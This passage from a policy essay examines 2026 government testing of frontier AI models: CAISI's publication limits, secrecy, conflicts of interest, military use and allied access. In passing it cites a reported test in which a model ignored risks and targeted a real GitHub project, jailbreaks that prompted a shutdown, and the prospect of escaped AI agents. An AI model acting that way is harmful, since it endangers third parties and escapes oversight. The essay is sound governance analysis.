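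But unlike the FAA, which can keep an aircraft on the ground, CAISI has no power to stop a model's release. AI companies that test their own models also aren't exercising government authority, as Boeing's employees were. Aviation has a settled idea of acceptable risk, too. Engineers design airliners so that a catastrophic failure of a system should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model that might help someone make a virus, so an AI company's employee authorised to certify models would have no clear rule to apply.

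A plane crash is also hard to hide, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates it. The United States has no equivalent for AI. On September 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government's framework for testing frontier models contained no public standard for reporting incidents, and that state laws would not have captured the Hugging Face breach. UK AISI had to investigate its own July incident. It was candid, but the next tester may not be, so an investigator independent of both the testers and the companies would be useful.

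The comparison with aviation is weakest on secrecy, because publishing the cause of a plane crash rarely helps anyone cause another, whereas publishing a way to make a model write exploits could help thousands of people do it.

### The June instruction to stop publishing

The claim that the White House told CAISI to stop publishing comes from a single Wall Street Journal report by Amrith Ramkumar, published on June 9, 2026. The report cited unnamed sources, and other outlets reprinted or summarised it. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409.

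The White House has not published the instruction. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the report. Later events mostly support it, though the Associated Press was too sweeping when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Several things have come out since June:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it contains |
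|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Test results for a Chinese model, with named American models for comparison |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Test results for a Chinese model, with averages for leading American models |
| October | DualChem, published by Scale AI | Results for about 30 frontier models on secret chemistry questions |
| October | Guidance on control incidents, with two other agencies | Voluntary practices |
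| November 24 | NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) | Draft methods for measuring how much a model helps its user |

NIST, CAISI's parent, also announced a new evaluation platform in July. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

None of the centre's own publications on this list reports on an American model. That was largely true before June as well. Edwards reported in May that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, but the public had seen detailed reports on only a few Chinese models. The instruction probably did more to prevent a habit of openness from developing than to end one.

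The motive for the instruction is unclear. The Journal linked it to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group. The GLM-5.2 report makes the security explanation less convincing, at least for scores, because within six weeks of the instruction CAISI published how well Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, could build browser exploits.

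In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that other researchers build on open findings and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

### What has to stay secret

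Some secrecy is necessary. Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn tests that are widely distributed. Publishing the details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers exploit it, and releasing intelligence about what a hostile state is building could expose the source. Developers also need to trust testers with their designs. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some of the secrecy around the June order may be unavoidable.

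None of this explains why the White House has kept the whole testing framework private. The order allows a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials may worry that a published definition would help developers stay just outside it, but developers can already opt out because the scheme is voluntary.

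Secrecy also hides mistakes. UK AISI disclosed the router error in its Zero Energy test, so readers can allow for it. A similar error in the NSA's classified benchmark might go unnoticed for years, especially as the NSA's director helps set the standard and applies it. When CAISI says nothing about an American model, the public must rely on the developer's system card or on UK AISI. UK AISI published detailed cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so American silence about that model's general ability protects very little.

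The June shutdown of Fable 5 shows how secrecy damages public trust. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, but without a public assessment of the jailbreak, outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak justified the shutdown.

### Ways to publish more

Officials do not have to choose between releasing a full report and releasing nothing. Different parts of an evaluation carry different risks.

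| Information | Main reason to withhold it | What testers could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train on them | The subjects, the number of questions and a few retired examples |
| Ways around safeguards | Attackers could copy them | The type of weakness, after the developer has fixed it |
| Capability scores | They show attackers which model to use | Overall results with their uncertainty, at release |
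| Company designs | Rivals could use them | The level of access testers had and what the company refused |
| Intelligence on adversaries | It could expose sources | A declassified warning, where possible |

The Kimi K3 assessment is already a mild form of redacted publication. The text of the NIST page reports that leading American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average in a simulated attack, but doesn't name them. Readers learn how dangerous these models have become, but attackers aren't told which one to use. Withholding the names also prevents readers from holding any particular company responsible for weak safeguards.

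Delaying publication works well for specific weaknesses, as it does for software flaws, but badly for capability scores, because defenders need the scores before open-weight models reach the same capabilities.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check what the public can't see. One precedent is JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. A few reviewers could examine the classified benchmark each year, then state publicly whether the official summary was accurate. It would be hard to find enough people who understand frontier models, can get a clearance and don't work for a developer, but even three or four good reviewers would be much better than none.

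Congress could also require a classified report on every covered frontier model and public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how often developers refused a request. By default, a short public summary should accompany each model's release, and officials should give Congress a written reason for each exception. Members of Congress have few technical staff and may not read the classified reports closely, but an official who has to explain in writing why a result must stay secret will probably withhold less.

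Zelikow and colleagues want public institutes to explain their judgements in terms that are "meaningful to anxious citizens and their representatives". A page on what testers tried, what they found and what they could not check would meet that standard, but a statement that a company has cooperated with the government would not.

### An unfair lead over smaller firms

Companies that work closely with the government learn before their rivals what officials consider dangerous, and they get free help from skilled testers. On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies that had not been at the White House meetings did not know what the framework contained.

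The framework excludes open models, so the companies that make them avoid a review of up to 30 days, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will turn to "government-approved" closed models instead. The exclusion also applies to Chinese open-weight models, although CAISI can test those without permission. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That is an overstatement while companies can still release models without review, but the worry is reasonable if large buyers start to insist on a review.

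Zelikow and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, arguing that a company with a special role and government support should not be able to turn that support into an unfair advantage. They point to earlier American limits on integration, which can be horizontal (combining with competitors) or vertical (owning other stages of the business, such as the chips or the cloud service). In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. The Air Mail Act of 1934 separated airlines with government mail contracts from aircraft makers, which broke up Boeing's parent company.

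The essay also mentions common carriers, businesses such as railways that had to serve the public on fair terms. For AI, a similar duty might stop a developer from denying a smaller competitor access to a model it sells to everyone else. The essay offers these precedents as suggestions and doesn't specify which limits to impose.

Breaking up AI companies in this way would be a drastic response to a testing programme. Google designs its own chips and runs a large cloud business, and both help pay for the frontier models the government wants to examine. Narrower limits would deal with most of the problem. A company could keep classified work in a separate unit and agree not to use government data in its products. Once a developer had fixed a new type of weakness, testers could describe it to every developer, including those without White House contacts. If the government began paying a large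 share of a company's costs, as it did with airmail, the case for limits on mergers and ownership would be much stronger.

Testers should also check their suppliers for conflicts of interest. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Scale helped CAISI build the DualChem benchmark. The centre should make sure Meta cannot see the questions, though the stake does not make the benchmark unfair.

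### When testing and military use share one relationship

A developer may sell the Pentagon the same model it gives the NSA to test. The company will find it harder to refuse a military request if the officials making it can also delay its next launch, and testers may hesitate to criticise a product that soldiers already depend on. This is a practical concern because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

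The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, criticised the June national security memorandum for dropping earlier protections. The Biden administration had issued a framework that banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The new memorandum directs agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law but has no comparable framework. It also refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many of these protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

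EPIC's criticism is about how agencies use AI, and there is no public evidence that an agency has used a model supplied for testing to watch anyone. The possibility still deserves attention because testers often receive versions with safeguards removed, and an agency that collects huge amounts of communications could find such a model useful for searching them. Axios reports that the August framework requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses each model. Those are good precautions against theft, but they would prevent government misuse only if someone independent read the logs.

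Testing agreements should ban agencies from using a test copy of a model in operations and require them to delete it when testing ends. An agency that wants to use the model should buy it under a separate contract, with different officials in charge. Inspectors general could check the logs and report to Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, could also do this, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its Democratic members.

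The FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would go further by putting oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Trahan told Nolan's readers that this oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA could still take part in cyber testing under a civilian lead, and probably should, but the company would deal with someone who has no use for the model after the test.

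## How much should allied governments share?

The developers with CAISI testing agreements are all American-owned, but attackers could use their models to attack a hospital in any country. An allied government wants the same early warning that Washington gets, and must rely on Washington and a handful of companies for it. Zelikow and colleagues wanted a coalition to do this work from the start. The United States has kept up its partnership with Britain since then, but in 2026 it twice interrupted British access to new models.

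### The coalition in the Hoover essay

The essay's reasons for a coalition are mostly practical. One is that the staff are multinational, which would also make nationalisation difficult. Another is that the supply of AI hardware outside China depends mainly on the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Allies could also pool capital and electricity. A country with spare power might host a secure data centre that would take years to get permits for in the United States. But Zelikow and colleagues want partners who are "ready, willing, and able", since only a few governments could protect such a site.

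They propose circles of countries of different sizes. The smallest would do the dangerous work, such as building harmful models to study them, and would grow out of the partnership between the American and British institutes. A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply chips and other hardware. In one version, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that agreed to regulate AI at home, and could enforce the deal by withholding hardware. The idea borrows from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear help to countries that gave up military uses. The authors did not yet endorse it, because governments had not settled their relations with their own companies. The widest circle would be scientific, built around an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The report's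 panel had thirty member countries in 2024 and was open to China.

The paper warns against automatically choosing Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as the small circle, though it is the obvious candidate. The alliance grew out of wartime cooperation in intercepting communications, and its membership has little to do with AI. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, are not members, although both matter a great deal to the chip supply. The paper instead favors drawing on the alliance's experience of building trust and protecting secrets across borders.

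They are also wary of copying nuclear arms control, because companies control the most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the bombs. A treaty that divided countries into "haves" and "have nots" would be premature before the haves had agreed on their own principles, and the record of universal agreements on biological and chemical weapons is discouraging. These are good reasons not to wait for a treaty, but they are weaker objections to a modest agreement to report accidents, which would not need inspectors.

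Nuclear history may be more useful as a warning about what happens when allies stop sharing. The essay mentions that the US-British nuclear partnership broke down and was later repaired. Congress ended most cooperation in 1946, Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two governments signed a new agreement in 1958. Cutting Britain off did not stop it from getting the technology, and both countries spent years duplicating work.

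### Britain's agreements and the September interruption

Under a memorandum of understanding, CAISI and UK AISI can test models together, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. UK AISI has its own voluntary agreements with developers, so its access does not formally depend on CAISI. For example, Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI when it signed with CAISI in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

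The September dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 showed how little that formal independence is worth. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, and British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

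LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI, and that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. If so, the institute's critical account of Mythos 5 probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision. Some doubt remains because OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

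By October 12 the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Narayan added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the reversal was real.

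### The European Union's wait for Mythos

The European Union had more trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small group, mainly American companies and government agencies. European officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, but a source told Bloomberg that any decision would probably need Washington's approval, according to Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported.

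Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides then argued for months about what kind of access ENISA would get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The June export-control order complicated the talks, and on July 1 the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. By September 10, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

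| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Tested it in April | Left out |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested it | Access by September 10 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access before release | No access as of September 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it before release | Testing it by September 11 |

ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That is about as long as the open-weight lag, which Raschka estimates at 93 days, so the delay used up much of the time early access was supposed to provide.

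According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said in May that once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the Commission would ensure that it got access to Mythos if needed. Those powers may have given the Commission more leverage over Anthropic, but they would be much less useful against an American export order, because a company facing contradictory demands from Brussels and Washington would almost certainly obey Washington.

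### The international network and the Paris Call

According to AISI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

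The network mostly shares methods. Its main product this year, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is a best-practice guide to tasks such as setting a test's objectives and choosing suitable tests. Common methods are useful because a score from Singapore means little to Canada if the two institutes ran the test differently. But membership does not give Kenya or Japan the right to access an unreleased model. Not all members treat the network as a common project, either. NIST said in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

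On November 9, 2026, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, France's leading developer, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

The fullest account of its promises is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promise to have a way of shutting their models down and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them. The signatories will build on the network's work to create a common evaluation framework, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in one public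 collection. They also promise stronger early warnings and reporting of serious incidents, and will consider setting up a dedicated cooperation body.

The American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but neither Britain nor Japan is on the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office released. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but perhaps by mistake.

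The French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the declaration would not work without regulators to follow it up. That seems right for outside testing, since a developer can decide which experts are qualified and when they may start. The promise of alerts is more likely to work, because a company can warn a foreign government about an escaped agent without handing over a model, and it has an interest in hearing such warnings from others.

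### What gets in the way

A tester who relies on classified information can share the full result only with governments that have agreed to protect it. Such agreements take time to negotiate and usually cover two countries, so a coalition needs many of them. On June 12, 2026, Canada and France announced one that covers AI, but it still had to enter into force (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France*, 2026). Because the NSA's cyber benchmark is secret, an ally might also learn that a model had passed the threshold without learning what the threshold was.

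Export rules can obstruct sharing even when everyone has a clearance. American law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague as an export, wherever the two people are. A joint team might need a licence before a British engineer could read an American engineer's notes. The June order showed that ordinary commercial controls can obstruct coalition work just as arms-export rules do.

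Companies also answer first to their home government. When Britain asked for an exemption from the June order, a source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the EU negotiating with the White House for access to a private company's product. Even after Washington lifted the order, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

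The sudden cutoff worried allies more than the length of the wait. Fortune (2026) reported that the cutoff revived European calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control. That would be hard to achieve soon, because the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Governments are funding it anyway, including Canada, which is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that Washington's volatility undercuts safety and governance around the world.

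It would help if the United States promised in writing to give an allied institute notice, say two weeks, and a reason before withdrawing its access, except in an emergency. The United States could also let allied testers work during the government's 30-day review under Executive Order 14409. Neither step would require a company to send its model weights abroad.

### The case for going it alone

Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Some of the same instincts support a national-only effort, though a president can hold that view and still share test results with Britain. Each additional partner gives spies another target. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the first atomic bombs, came to Los Alamos with the British mission. A single government can also act faster, and it doesn't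 have to worry that an ally will pass on what it learns to a competing company.

This case is strongest for the most dangerous material, such as a model trained on classified records of attacks, and weak for testing commercial models that developers will soon sell abroad. The United States would lose the help of UK AISI, the better funded of the two institutes, and American companies could lose customers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says the June order signals to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI. Allies also have ways to push back. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

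### The case for including China

Other governments want a much wider arrangement. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, said UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Canada has proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the board that monitors the global financial system, to evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked G7 leaders for an international forum on testing standards (SecurityWeek).

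Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has urged China to cooperate with the United States and France on regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. One practical reason to cooperate is that Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. If Moonshot let foreign testers examine a model a month before publishing it, defenders everywhere would have that month to prepare. An agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could also do damage abroad before anyone outside China knew where it came from.

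Sharing test methods is risky because they can also help an attacker. A Chinese official who learned how UK AISI gets a model to attack a network could use the same techniques to build a better attacker. A hostile agency that knew which abilities worry American testers would also know where to concentrate. At the G7 summit Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes, and asked for closer cooperation between democracies' security agencies.

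Zelikow and colleagues sensibly propose keeping China out of the small defence circle but admitting it to the suppliers' group if it creates its own safety institute, much as NATO members share nuclear secrets among themselves while belonging to the wider Nuclear Suppliers Group. Reports of escaped AI agents and basic containment methods seem safe to share with China, but working jailbreaks, unpatched flaws and methods for extracting weapons knowledge do not. China might share little in return, but the other countries would lose little by trying.

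### What an ally without a frontier developer can offer

Britain's main contribution is UK AISI's skill in testing, which it developed even though no British-owned company makes frontier models. A smaller country could specialise in something narrower. Testers in Kenya or Singapore, for example, could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili or Malay, which American testers would find hard to do well.

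Allies also see different attacks. A Norwegian agency may notice criminals using an open-weight model against oil platforms before anyone in Washington does. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 provides for sharing this kind of information, with sensitive reports sent through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The United States can share intelligence with its allies too, as when American officials briefed Britain's cyber agency on the cryptographic weaknesses that AI had found.

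Computing power is harder to offer, because few allies have much to spare. Those with cheap electricity could host test facilities if they could keep them secure. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) reports that Bengio and several European research groups have proposed that countries pool their computing, data and talent to develop advanced AI together. A joint model would give allies an alternative if Washington cut them off again, but it would take years and a lot of money. A good team of testers costs far less and gives American developers a reason to keep sharing their models.
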